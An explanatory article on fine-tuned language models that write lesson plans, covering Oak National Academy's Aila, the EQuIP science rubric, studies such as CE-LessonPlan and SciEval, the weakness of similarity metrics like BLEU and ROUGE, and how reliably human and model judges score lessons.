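# Fine-tuned language models as writers of teaching materials: what can go wrong, and how review and classroom pilots catch it

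## What is a fine-tuned lesson generator, and what standards must its lessons meet?

A lesson generator is a language model, together with its instructions and any documents it receives, that produces teaching materials (lesson plans, slides, worksheets, quizzes and answer keys). A fine-tuned lesson generator uses a model that the developer has trained further on data from teaching, such as existing lesson plans or experts' ratings of them, before any teacher uses it. The developer hopes that a professional reviewer would accept the lessons with few changes.

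Many teachers already use AI to prepare lessons. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) covered 545 US school teachers in April and May, and 62% had used AI in their work. Of those, 69% (about 43% of all respondents) had used it to make study guides, quizzes or classroom materials, and 52% (about 32% of all respondents) had used it to write or plan lessons. Regular use was less common, with 44% of all respondents reporting that they used AI for planning and administration on zero days in an average week. The survey did not separate fine-tuned models from other AI tools, so the number of teachers using them is unknown from this data. Gallup's *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) put AI use among US educators at 59% last year, and *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reported that use had held steady over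 the past year.

### From request to classroom

A teacher of ten-year-olds who wants a lesson on why puddles disappear might use Aila, the lesson assistant of Oak National Academy, an English public body that publishes free lessons. Oak's government transparency record from December 2024, *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, describes what happens next.

She types a subject, an age band or a title. The software creates an empty plan with fixed headings and searches Oak's own lessons for similar ones. She can pick one as a starting point. The software then sends a language model (at that date OpenAI's GPT-4o) her messages, any lesson she chose, the plan so far and instructions on format and voice, with a check for Americanisms. The model fills in the headings: learning outcomes, prior knowledge, likely misconceptions, keywords, a starter quiz, rounds of explanation and practice, and an exit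 quiz. She accepts each part or asks for changes, such as a harder task. Meanwhile, a separate instance of a language model screens the text for unsafe content, and the software stops the lesson if that content is toxic. This screening doesn't check whether the answer key is right. At the end, she downloads the plan, slides, worksheet and quizzes as editable files to use in class.

Separately, Oak uses a judge model, a language model that scores lessons, to assess Aila's output against Oak's teaching rubric. Oak uses teachers' feedback to bring the judge closer to their standards. The scores help Oak compare models and check that improving one aspect of the lessons has not made another worse. They do not replace a teacher's own reading of a lesson before teaching it.

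Oak built Aila on an existing model without fine-tuning it. Aila is still a fair guide to the process, because fine-tuning would change the model that writes the lesson, but the request, scoring, editing and teaching could all stay the same.

### Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The likelihoods depend on billions of stored numbers called weights, which the original developer set by training the model on a very large body of text.

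Prompting means steering the model through the text it receives, without changing its weights. "Write a one-hour lesson on evaporation for ten-year-olds, with a five-question quiz" is a prompt, and so are the pages of standing instructions that a product like Aila adds without showing the teacher.

Retrieval also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it adds documents to the prompt. The software converts each stored lesson into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the teacher's request, finds the closest lessons and adds one or more of them to the prompt. Oak's collection holds about 10,000 lessons, some of which are searchable this way, and a second model ranks the results. The retrieved lesson gives the model reliable material to work from, but the model can still depart from it.

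Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. In supervised fine-tuning the developer collects pairs, each made of a request and a good lesson that answers it, and trains the model to reproduce the lesson. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *SciEval*, describe one such generator, LessonPlanLM, whose developers fine-tuned an open Chinese model, Qwen2, on more than 100,000 lesson plans. If *x* is the request and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the tokens of the example lesson, the training adjusts the weights to reduce

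L = −Σₜ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

Each token to which the model assigned a low probability adds a large term to the training loss, and training makes that token more likely next time. After enough examples, the model writes in their style without being instructed to. But the loss weights every token equally, so a wrong digit in an answer key is one term among several thousand and counts no more than an unusual adjective. If an example lesson contains such an error, the model learns to reproduce it.

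Adjusting all the weights takes a great deal of memory, so developers often use a shortcut called low-rank adaptation. Li and colleagues used it to fine-tune a small model for scoring lessons (not for writing them). They froze each chosen table of weights *W* and trained only a correction, the product of two much thinner tables:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the correction needs only 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. This makes fine-tuning feasible for a university group or a small publisher.

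Reinforcement learning trains the model without example lessons to copy. The model writes several lessons for the same request, a scorer gives each one a number, and training makes the higher-scoring lessons more likely. Over many rounds, the average score rises. Teachers could do the scoring, but training needs far more lessons than they have time to read, so a judge model that imitates their ratings usually does it instead. The result depends on what the score covers, so if it leaves out whether the practical activity fits into an hour, training does nothing to make it fit.

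A developer can combine all of these, for example by fine-tuning a model on a publisher's lessons and then giving it retrieved lessons to work from.

### Why a developer would fine-tune

The clearest reason to fine-tune is house style. A publisher with thousands of lessons in one format can train that format into the model instead of describing it in every prompt. A related reason is curriculum fit. General models are trained on lessons from many countries, but a publisher wants the sequence, vocabulary and age levels of one curriculum. Retrieval is a serious alternative for this purpose, because when a curriculum changes, a developer using retrieval swaps the documents, while one who has fine-tuned must train again. Oak also stresses that Aila does not depend on any one model, so it can switch to a better one when it appears. The owner of a fine-tuned model is tied to the underlying model,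 at least until the next round of training.

Cost is a fairly weak reason to fine-tune a model, at least for single lessons. Li and colleagues list GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, at 60 US cents per million output tokens, so a 6,000-word lesson costs about half a cent to write. The saving from fine-tuning matters more when the alternative is one of the largest models, or when a product calls a model many times for each lesson.

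The better case for small models is that they can run locally. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion weights. These take up about eight gigabytes in a common format and about two when compressed. A school could run the model on its own computer, without a reliable internet connection and without sending notes about pupils to an outside company. Small models are generally less capable than large ones. Fine-tuning is meant to make up the difference on one narrow job, but whether it improves the lessons has to be tested.

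### A professional standard: the EQuIP rubric

Teachers and publishers had written standards for lessons long before language models were used to write them. One of the most detailed is the EQuIP (Educators Evaluating the Quality of Instructional Products) rubric for US school science. Achieve, an education organisation, and the National Science Teaching Association (NSTA) first developed it in 2014 to judge how well lessons fit the Next Generation Science Standards (NGSS).

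Those standards divide science learning into three "dimensions": the practices of scientists, such as planning an investigation; core ideas, such as energy; and concepts that cut across the sciences, such as cause and effect. In NextGenScience's *EQuIP Rubric for Lessons & Units* (2016), a single lesson faces twelve criteria in three categories:

- NGSS 3D Design: making sense of a phenomenon or solving a problem drives the learning; the lesson builds all three dimensions; pupils' tasks combine them.
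- NGSS Instructional Supports: the scenario is authentic; pupils can express their ideas and respond to feedback; the lesson builds on prior learning; the science is accurate; teachers get guidance for pupils with different needs.
- Monitoring NGSS Student Progress: tasks produce observable evidence of learning; checks during the lesson inform the teaching; there is guidance for scoring pupils' work; the tasks are accessible and unbiased.

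Reviewers judge units, which are longer sequences of lessons, on seven more criteria. They mark the evidence for each criterion as None, Inadequate, Adequate or Extensive, and note where in the material they found it. They then rate each category from 0 to 3. A total of about 8 or 9 suggests an overall rating of E (example of high-quality design), about 6 or 7 suggests E/I (high quality if improved), 3 to 5 suggests R (revision needed), and anything lower suggests N (not ready to review). When reviewers are vetting material for approval, they stop if the design category is rated below 2.

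The invented puddle lesson shows how a criterion works. Suppose the generator's draft opens with a photograph of a puddle at nine o'clock and another of dry ground at noon. The next slide states that the water evaporated and defines the word. Pupils copy the definition, fill in the gaps on a worksheet and take a vocabulary quiz. Criterion A of the design category reads, "Making sense of phenomena and/or designing solutions to a problem drive student learning." A reviewer would find a phenomenon on the first slide, but it doesn't drive the learning, because the rest of the lesson would be the same without the photographs. The reviewer would likely mark the criterion Inadequate, which limits the category score to 1 at most and ends an approval review.

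The teacher could rearrange the lesson so that pupils first draw where they think the water went. They then weigh an open dish of water and a covered one at intervals through the day, and redraw their pictures using the idea of particles too small to see. The definition comes last. The facts and topic are the same, but the puddle is now the reason for each activity, so the mark could rise to Adequate or higher.

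Judging this well takes practice. NextGenScience advises at least two days of training and prefers a team to a single reviewer. At NSTA, three experienced reviewers rate a unit separately, then meet and discuss the evidence until they agree. The rubric defines a lesson as more than a single activity, so it doesn't cover stand-alone quizzes or worksheets, which teachers very commonly make with AI.

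### Other standards, and where they disagree

EdReports, a US organisation, reviews year-long programmes, so it could not review a single generated lesson. According to its *Understanding Gateways*, reviews have three stages. In the first two, reviewers check alignment, meaning whether the materials cover the required standards in suitable depth. In the third, they check usability for teachers and pupils. According to the Kentucky Department of Education's *How to Read an EdReports Review*, only programmes that meet expectations at both alignment stages go on to the usability stage.

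In England, Oak National Academy's *Oak's curricula* lists six principles: a curriculum should be evidence-informed, rich in knowledge and vocabulary, sequenced and coherent, flexible, accessible, and diverse. These principles describe good curricula in general and don't include a rating scale. To illustrate sequencing, McCrea writes in *Our 6 principles guiding our approach to curriculum* that pupils should learn about squares and square roots before Pythagoras' theorem. A lesson on the theorem can therefore be excellent in itself but still be taught too early.

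The systems sometimes conflict. EQuIP reviewers look for extra tasks for pupils who struggle and extensions for those who are ahead. McCrea, writing as Oak's head of curriculum design, argues that pupils should study the same content where possible, and that worksheets at three levels of difficulty have generally not been shown to raise attainment much and may widen gaps. The first version of the puddle lesson, with its early definition and vocabulary quiz, would probably also trouble an Oak reviewer less than an EQuIP reviewer. So a developer who fine-tunes a model "to professional standards" has to choose whose standards to use, and the training builds that choice into the model's weights.

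### Four meanings of "quality"

People who call a generated lesson good may mean any of four things, and the puddle lesson could have each without the others.

A lesson's content may be correct, with a true explanation of evaporation and an answer key that matches the questions. The lesson may fit the curriculum, meaning it teaches what this year group should learn at this point. A correct lesson on evaporation doesn't fit a class that covered the topic last year. The lesson may have a sound teaching design, with activities in a sensible order and tasks that call for the thinking it is meant to develop. The first draft above was correct and could have been on the right topic for the year, but its design was poor. Finally, pupils may learn from the lesson, so that a week later they can explain why wet washing dries.

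A single score can hide a lesson's weakness on one criterion. Scientific accuracy is one of five lesson criteria in EQuIP's supports category, and a lesson can score 2 out of 3 in that category with adequate evidence on only four of them, as long as authenticity is one of the four. If the lesson earns full marks in the other two categories, its total is 8, which is within the range for the top rating, even if reviewers marked the science Inadequate. NextGenScience calls the total an approximate guide and lets reviewers depart from it, as a sensible team would here, but a program that only adds up the numbers would still give the lesson the top rating.

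Pupils' learning is the hardest of the four to establish, because nobody can measure it by reading the lesson. EdReports says in its published questions and answers that its reviews "focus on how materials are designed rather than on their effectiveness". EQuIP reviewers also examine documents. The difference between good and bad materials may be large. McCrea cites researcher Roberto Agodini's estimate that the best curricula produce at least 25% more learning than the worst, whatever the quality of the teacher. Someone has to teach a generated lesson and test the class to find out where it falls in that range.

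## Does fine-tuning make generated lessons better?

Researchers have mostly judged fine-tuned lesson generators by the written plans they produce. They ask teachers to choose between two plans, have specialists rate the plans, or use software to measure how much wording a plan shares with an existing text. On these measures, plans from fine-tuned systems tend to score higher than plans from the original models, and sometimes as high as plans written by teachers. They score little or no better than plans from a strong general model with good prompts. These studies did not test whether pupils learned more.

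It is also hard to tell how much of a gain comes from fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned model usually differs from the models it is compared with in other ways, such as its size or the documents it receives. Few researchers have isolated the effect by comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning, with the same prompts and documents.

### How CE-LessonPlan works

In *A Compress-Expand Framework for Automatic Lesson Plan Generation*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the CE-LessonPlan system in enough detail to follow each step. They work at a Chinese education company and a university in Guangzhou.

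The researchers began with 139,512 lesson plans. They crawled some from educational websites and had GPT-4 write the others by showing it part of a real plan and asking for a new version. They split the plans into components, such as the objectives or the teaching procedure, and fine-tuned Qwen2-72B, an open model, to write a component when given the subject, year group, chapter and topic. Half of the training examples also included an existing plan for the same topic, so that the model would learn to work from a reference.

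When someone requests a lesson, the software retrieves several existing plans and the matching textbook passage. The fine-tuned model then does two jobs. As the "compressor", it merges the retrieved plans into one. As the "expander", it drafts another plan from the textbook passage and whatever the model already knows about the topic. The software combines the two drafts as it writes them, token by token. At each step it picks the token that maximises

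α log P(expander) + (1 − α) log P(compressor),

where each P is the probability that the expander or the compressor gives to that token.

Suppose the next word could be "particles" or "heat". The expander gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the compressor gives them 0.1 and 0.5. If α is 0.5, the two count equally and "heat" scores higher. If α is 0.8, the expander, which is the textbook side, counts for more and "particles" scores higher. Huang and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 0.9 and found that 0.8 gave the most overlap with the textbook. The model then writes the final version with the blended draft in its prompt as a reference.

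### What the scores show

Huang and colleagues compared each plan with the textbook using ROUGE, an automatic measure of shared wording. ROUGE-1 counts the single words the two texts have in common, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, allowing gaps. Trained expert annotators also rated the plans on 24 criteria across seven components. The paper does not state the top of the rating scale, so the ratings can only be compared with each other.

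| System | ROUGE-1 | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B, not fine-tuned | 6.6 | 1.951 |
| Fine-tuned model, without compressor or expander | 7.3 | none reported |
| Fine-tuned model with textbook expander only | 18.1 | 2.273 |
| Full CE-LessonPlan | 14.8 | 2.276 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 6.7 | 2.207 |
| GPT-4o with textbook content | 14.0 | none reported |
| GPT-4 with self-critique | 13.3 | 2.255 |

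The full system clearly beats its base model, but the base model had neither the fine-tuning nor the documents. Fine-tuning alone raised ROUGE-1 by less than a point and left ROUGE-L unchanged at 6.236. Adding textbook content more than doubled ROUGE-1 for both GPT-4o and the fine-tuned model. Some of that gain is circular, since a model given the textbook will use more of its words.

The fine-tuning may still have helped. Training on lesson plans is supposed to improve how a lesson is put together, which overlap with a textbook would not measure. Human ratings might have shown an improvement, but Huang and colleagues report none for the fine-tuned model without documents. So we can't tell how much of the rise from 1.951 to 2.276 came from fine-tuning.

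Fine-tuning looks less impressive next to the self-critique method, in which GPT-4 drafts each component, criticises it against criteria written by people and revises it. This method uses prompts and no extra training, yet its score came within 0.021 of CE-LessonPlan's. The gap depends on how the components are weighted, and a plain average of the seven component ratings would widen it to about 0.09.

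The component ratings are more informative than the average. CE-LessonPlan scored highest for analysing pupils' needs, setting objectives and identifying the key and difficult points. For the teaching procedure, which is the part the teacher carries out in class, it scored 2.185, behind GPT-4o (2.295) and self-critique (2.366). A puddle lesson could have a clear objective and a perceptive note on pupils' misconceptions, but a procedure that only has pupils copy out a definition.

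Huang and colleagues also had three experienced teachers compare generated plans with 28 written by educators, without knowing which were which. For the analysis of pupils' needs, the teachers preferred the generated plan in 60% of comparisons and the human one in 4%. For the procedure, they preferred the generated plan in 23%, the human one in 19%, and judged the rest ties. The human plans came from an education website, and Huang and colleagues note that the plans they collected include work by novices as well as experts, so matching them is easier than matching an expert's plans.

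### Learning from uneven plans

Huang and colleagues added the compressor because those plans vary in quality, and they worried that retrieving a poor one would make the new plan worse. But the compressor only handles plans retrieved during generation. The paper describes no similar filter for the training data, so the model presumably learned from the weak plans as well as the good ones.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model what is common in its examples, which may not be what is best. If most of the collected plans on evaporation open with a definition, the model's plans will tend to open with one too. Huang and colleagues also trained their model partly on plans written by GPT-4, even though they complain that plans from the closely related GPT-4o are vague and thin on textbook content. Giving GPT-4 a real example each time probably helped, but it would not have added a good classroom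 activity that both GPT-4 and the example lacked.

The compressor also can't reliably distinguish good plans from bad ones. It works from a prompt with a few worked examples, and the retrieved plans aren't labelled to show which ones an expert wrote. If four out of five included the false claim that water must boil before it can evaporate, the merged version would probably include it too.

### Other comparisons with teachers and general models

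LessonPlanLM (2025) also combines fine-tuning on real lesson plans with retrieval. According to OwnYourAI's *Knowledge-Enhanced Large Language Models for Automatic Lesson Plan Generation*, a software vendor's summary of the research, the evaluation covered structure, accuracy, logic and language. The largest version scored 2.843 overall, the highest of the models compared. Expert teachers preferred its structure to that of human-written plans in 44% of comparisons and rated the two as tied on logic in 74%. The vendor doesn't report how often LessonPlanLM lost, so teachers may have preferred its structure much more often than that of the human-written plans, or slightly less often.

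*Connecting Feedback to Choice* (Sarkar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares US mathematics lesson plans written by a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13b, a fairly small open model, with plans written by a prompted GPT-4 and by human curriculum designers. Between March and July 2024, sixteen teachers, each with more than ten years' experience, judged 529 pairs of plans without knowing the source. For each pair, they chose the better warm-up, main tasks, closing activity and overall plan.

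Across all four choices, the teachers preferred GPT-4 to the fine-tuned model 57.7% of the time. They preferred the human plans to GPT-4's 58.7% of the time and to the fine-tuned model's 53.6% of the time. Oddly, the fine-tuned model lost to GPT-4 but did better than GPT-4 against the human plans. Chance may explain some of that. Only 133 pairs compared the two models directly, so the margin of error is about eight points either way if each pair counts once.

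The results also varied by age group. For high school lessons, teachers chose the fine-tuned model over the human designers 59.2% of the time, and Sarkar and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helped it with more complex content. That figure comes from 65 pairs and has a margin of error of about 12 points. For elementary school lessons, teachers clearly preferred the human plans. They liked how these plans got pupils talking and working together, and often found that the generated plans had too few discussion prompts. Both models did best on closing activities, where teachers preferred their versions to the human ones.

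The comparison also put the human designers at a disadvantage, because both models wrote each plan for the stated objectives, while the human plan was the nearest match that a search could find in an online collection. The study cannot isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because GPT-4 was a much stronger model to begin with and there was no untuned LLaMA-2-13b for comparison. It does show that fine-tuning a small model on expert plans was not enough to outperform GPT-4.

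InnoSpark, a model built for education, has the best result of any specialised model. In *ELMES+*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 experts to score it blind alongside Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on four tasks: tutoring, explaining a topic, writing questions and planning a lesson that spans several subjects. InnoSpark averaged 3.98 on a five-point scale, ahead of Gemini at 3.92.

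InnoSpark's lead over Gemini is unreliable. For three of the four models, including these two, the experts' average scores for lesson planning and tutoring match to three decimal places, and so do the variances. This looks like a copying error in the table. Without lesson planning, Gemini has the higher plain average across the other three tasks, 4.17 to 3.98. Liu and colleagues also don't describe how InnoSpark's developers trained it, so even a reliable lead would be little evidence about the effect of fine-tuning.

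The term "fine-tuned" can mislead. A Swedish thesis, *Fine-tuning for Lesson Planning*, drew on interviews with nine teachers who had used ChatGPT-4 and a "fine-tuned" assistant. The abstract discusses the assistant's system prompt but mentions no training data, so the assistant may have been a general model with standing instructions.

### Why likeness to a good plan is weak evidence

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so many developers compare generated plans with reference plans automatically. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Pedagogy-Aligned Lesson Plans in Cybersecurity Education*, Althagafi, Almasre and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to produce three learning objectives, a learning theory and a teaching strategy for each topic in a Saudi university diploma. The model's automatic scores on 40 test items were very high, at 73.5 for BLEU and 97.4 for BERTScore F1, both out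 of 100.

BLEU measures how many of the generated text's words and phrases also appear in the reference. If *p*₁ is the share of single words that match, *p*₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four, then for texts of equal length

BLEU = 100 × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^¼.

A generated text also loses points if it is shorter than the reference. BERTScore compares meaning instead of looking for exact matches. Like retrieval, it compares lists of numbers, but it uses a separate list for each word, based on the word's context.

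Suppose a reference plan for the puddle lesson contains this sentence:

"As the puddle dries in the sun, the water turns into vapour."

A generator writes:

"As the puddle dries in the sun, the water turns into air."

The second sentence contains a mistake that children commonly make. But 11 of its 12 words match the reference, as do 10 of 11 two-word sequences, 9 of 10 three-word sequences and 8 of 9 four-word sequences, so its BLEU score is about 90. Its BERTScore would probably be high too, since "air" and "vapour" appear in similar contexts. "Sunshine warms puddles until they evaporate" is correct but shares no words with the reference, so its BLEU score is zero.

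An output that perfectly matches its reference is only as good as that reference. In the cybersecurity study, the references were written by another AI, a customised version of ChatGPT that Althagafi and colleagues set up to produce 119 entries. Eight professionals reviewed the nine entries from one course, mostly favourably, but nobody reviewed the other 110. The researchers then enlarged the set to 265 entries, partly by rewording objectives, such as by changing "describe" to "explain". The 40 test items appear to come from this enlarged set, so some may have had near-copies in the training data, which alone could raise the scores.

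Althagafi and colleagues didn't test GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, and no expert or class tried the fine-tuned model's plans. So far, the similarity scores show only that one model learned to write like another. The researchers acknowledge that these scores can't capture everything about teaching, and they propose expert review and classroom trials as next steps.

CE-LessonPlan shows that similarity scores can rise without much improvement in quality. Removing the compressor raised ROUGE-1 from 14.8 to 18.1 but barely changed the human rating. Huang and colleagues suggest that the version closer to the textbook was less like a lesson plan and harder to teach from.

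### Reading level, where fine-tuning beat prompts

The case for fine-tuning is stronger when the goal is narrow and easy to measure. In *Classroom AI* (2026), Oh, Whang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini into six versions for readers from early elementary school to adults. The models answered questions such as "What is gravity?" rather than writing whole lessons. Compared with prompting, fine-tuning raised the share of answers at the intended level by an average of 35.64 percentage points.

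The training data came from other language models. Oh and colleagues had LLaMA 3.1 70B answer each question under 54 different instructions, varying the audience and the maximum sentence length. They sorted the answers by level with seven readability formulas and trained each version on the matching group, using nearly 1.3 million questions and answers in all. One of the formulas, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, is

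0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

Oh and colleagues then scored the fine-tuned models with the same seven formulas, so they had trained the models to do well on the test. They also tried an eighth formula that they had kept out of training, and found a similar improvement. But the eighth formula uses word length and sentence length, much as several of the others do.

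They also surveyed 208 people, mostly university students. When participants ranked six answers to the same question from easiest to hardest, their order largely agreed with the intended one (a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). So adult readers do notice the difference in difficulty, but the surveys included no children.

Readability formulas don't measure accuracy. The puddle sentence ending in "air" scores about one school grade easier on the Flesch-Kincaid formula than the correct one ending in "vapour", because it has one fewer syllable. A simple sentence can also contain a hard idea. One participant said that young pupils would struggle to understand part of a computer network however clearly the model explained it. Oh and colleagues accept that their method does not address conceptual difficulty.

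### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may teach a model style without substance. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. At first, human raters judged many of the models' answers as good as ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but closed little of the gap in factual knowledge, except on tasks the training data covered heavily.

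Lesson plans are easy to imitate because they have standard headings and their objectives begin with familiar verbs. CE-LessonPlan's ratings are consistent with this. Its clearest successes were in the objectives and other front matter, and it did less well on the procedure, though its documents may also have contributed to this difference.

Fine-tuning can also make a model invent more facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues trained a Google model on question-and-answer pairs, varying how many of the facts were new to it. The model learned the new facts slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions it could previously answer. One explanation is that the training teaches a model to state things it has no basis for. Stopping the training early avoided much of the damage.

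Lesson plans contain many facts that a general model may not know, such as what is in chapter 12 of a particular physics textbook. Training a model to produce such details from memory risks the effect that Gekhman and colleagues found. Including the textbook passage in the training example should reduce this risk, because the model can then learn to copy from the source. Huang and colleagues included a reference plan in only half of their examples.

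More recent work suggests that a loss of accuracy can sometimes be avoided. Oh and colleagues' six fine-tuned models did about as well as the original GPT-4o-mini on 10,876 multiple-choice science questions. The answers used to train them came from another general model and probably contained few facts that were new to GPT-4o-mini, so this was a weak test of whether fine-tuning reduces accuracy. Picking the right option is also easier than writing a full explanation without a mistake.

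Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also weaken a model's safety training, even when the new examples are harmless.

### Would a current general model do as well?

A current general model would very probably write better lessons than older fine-tuned models. In the comparison by Sarkar and colleagues, a prompted GPT-4, first released in 2023, beat the fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13b, and with self-critique it nearly matched CE-LessonPlan. General models have improved a great deal since then, so a current one would probably do better still. This is an inference, because the published comparisons don't test the latest general models against these older systems.

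Recent studies tend to test either fine-tuned models or general ones, not both. Liu (2025), for example, used automatic measures to compare 15 physics lesson plans from five general models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but tested no fine-tuned model. There has also been no common test. *LessonBench-V1* (2026) is an attempt to supply one, with 647 human-written lessons on 240 topics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and computer science. Having every generator attempt the same topics would help, but if developers score the results by their likeness to the human lessons, they will face the same problem as with the puddle sentences.

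Good prompts also have limits. In *Lesson planning with ChatGPT for inquiry-based biology instruction*, researchers asked GPT-4o for lessons that would teach pupils how scientific inquiry works. Twenty-two plans earned less than half of the available marks, and only five reached 75%. The biology was generally accurate, but many plans taught facts about biology instead. Fine-tuning on good inquiry lessons might correct this, but fine-tuning on unfiltered lessons from a web crawl could make it worse if most of them also teach facts.

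Even the reading-level result might be possible without fine-tuning. Oh and colleagues generated their training answers by prompting a model, then used the formulas to select the ones at the right level. A developer could do the same for each new request by generating several answers and keeping one that passes. This would take more computation per answer, though a better general model might get the level right on the first try.

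Small models that run on a school's own computer have more to gain from fine-tuning, since the strongest general models can't run there. *Fine-Tuned Small LLMs* (Fang, 2026) describes a study of this case. Four curriculum specialists used two rubrics to rate material for three age groups from five families of open models. Every specialist rated every combination, so no model could score higher just because it was given more lenient raters. The two rubrics make it possible to check whether a model's rank depends on the choice of criteria. The public description of the data explains this design but doesn't include the ratings.

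## How reliable are rubric scores for lessons?

A rubric score is unreliable if another competent reviewer would score the same lesson quite differently. A score can be reliable without being valid if reviewers agree about features that have little to do with how much pupils learn.

Reviewers working alone often disagree, though training can make them agree much more. Judge models' scores for lessons have mostly matched experts' scores poorly, but the published tests used small or old models. The link between experts' ratings and pupils' results looks weak for textbooks and appears to be untested for single lessons.

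### How often human raters agree

Li and colleagues needed a large set of scored lessons for SciEval, their test of judge models. Official EQuIP reports rate whole units, so two science education researchers copied out the score and reasons for each criterion and looked for the evidence that belonged to each lesson. They first worked separately on 29 lessons and recorded the same score 60.6% of the time.

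Some of those matches were luck. If two people each gave the top mark to 70% of lessons without reading them, they would both give it to about 49% of the lessons. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each score. Here it was about 49%, so

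κ = (0.606 − 0.490) / (1 − 0.490) = 0.116 / 0.510 ≈ 0.227.

In other words, the two researchers got less than a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

A senior researcher then led two meetings about the disagreements, and the pair agreed on rules for borderline cases. When they scored the same 29 lessons again, they agreed 89.7% of the time and kappa rose to 0.724. They had just discussed those lessons, so memory may explain part of the improvement. A later check, in which the pair separately coded 24 lessons from the main set, is more convincing, with a kappa of 0.858.

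These figures measure how consistently two people matched scores in a report to individual lessons, not how consistently they would have judged the lessons from scratch.

*Judging the Judges* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing that. Two science education experts each marked whether they agreed with each of the EQuIP scores that three language models had given to 12 science units. Agreement between the experts (kappa) was about 0.49 for Earth science, 0.47 for life science and 0.29 for physical science.

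One lesson shows why the experts disagreed. In it, pupils aged about eight build sculptures that balance on a point. One expert gave it a 3, the top mark, because the pupils predict, test and revise. The other gave it a 1, because nothing prompts them to use ideas about force or balance, and the task could pass for arts and crafts. Both descriptions could be accurate, but the experts differed over whether children can be doing science without having to use a scientific idea explicitly.

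A shared scoring rule would settle disagreements between reviewers that more careful reading wouldn't, but the scores would then depend on who wrote the rule. Reviewers at NSTA discuss a unit until they agree, which produces a single score but can hide how much they disagreed at first.

### Judge models against SciEval's scores

The finished SciEval dataset contains 273 lessons, each scored from 0 to 3 on 13 criteria, which makes 3,549 scores. Li and colleagues kept 55 lessons for testing. They compared the models' scores with the dataset's using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

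κ_w = 1 − (average squared gap between the raters) / (average squared gap expected by chance).

If the dataset gives a lesson a score of 3 and the model gives it a 2, the squared gap is 1. If the model gives it a 0, the squared gap is 9.

Each model also had to cite evidence from the lesson. The last column below gives the share of its cited sentences that were close in meaning to evidence in the dataset.

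| Judge model | Same score | Weighted kappa | Evidence matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 0.040 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.0% | 0.057 | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 53.9% | 0.000 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.9% | 0.162 | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 49.3% | 0.201 | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, fine-tuned with augmented data | 45.5% | 0.257 | 28.4% |

Qwen3-4B-Thinking's results show why percent agreement alone isn't enough to judge reliability. It matched the dataset's scores more often than any other model, yet its kappa was zero. Its other results are exactly what a model would get by giving every lesson the same score. One score was so common that doing so would match the dataset more than half the time.

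Fine-tuning helped the Instruct version of the same small model. It helped more when Li and colleagues used translation to create extra training examples of the rarer scores and removed some examples of the most common score. Even then, the model's kappa was 0.257, close to what the two human coders achieved before their meetings.

The evidence given for the scores got worse as the scores improved. The share of matching evidence fell from 36.0% to 28.4% in the best-scoring version, and to 11.4% in the version without the extra examples. For a lesson about weather balloon data, both the original model and a fine-tuned one gave the correct score of 3. The fine-tuned model named the right scientific practice and added a page reference in the style of an official report, but the page was wrong, so a teacher checking the score would have looked in the wrong place.

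The dataset may explain some of the poor results. About 42% of its scores are zeros, which the coders entered when they found no evidence in the official report that they could trace to that lesson. A lesson could meet a criterion without the report mentioning it, and a judge model that found the evidence in the lesson and gave it a 2 would then be marked wrong. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash failed to predict scores of 0 or 1, so they scored very poorly on these cases, perhaps sometimes unfairly.

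SciEval also provides little evidence about whether a model can identify a bad lesson. Its lessons come from respected programmes, and only 135 of its 3,549 scores are 1 (Inadequate). Li and colleagues used 101 of those for training, which left about 34 for the test.

Some criteria may be harder for models to judge than others. *How reliable are large language models in analyzing the quality of written lesson plans?* (Hauk and Soujon, 2025) examined plans from a teacher internship programme. According to Li and colleagues, the study found that models came close to human judgements on some criteria but struggled to judge how well a lesson holds together and how deep its learning design goes. The two versions of the puddle lesson differed in those qualities.

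### Stronger judge models

*Judging the Judges* used larger models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) as judges. On average, the two experts accepted 87.1% of Gemini's scores, 84.3% of GPT-4o's and 37.0% of Claude's.

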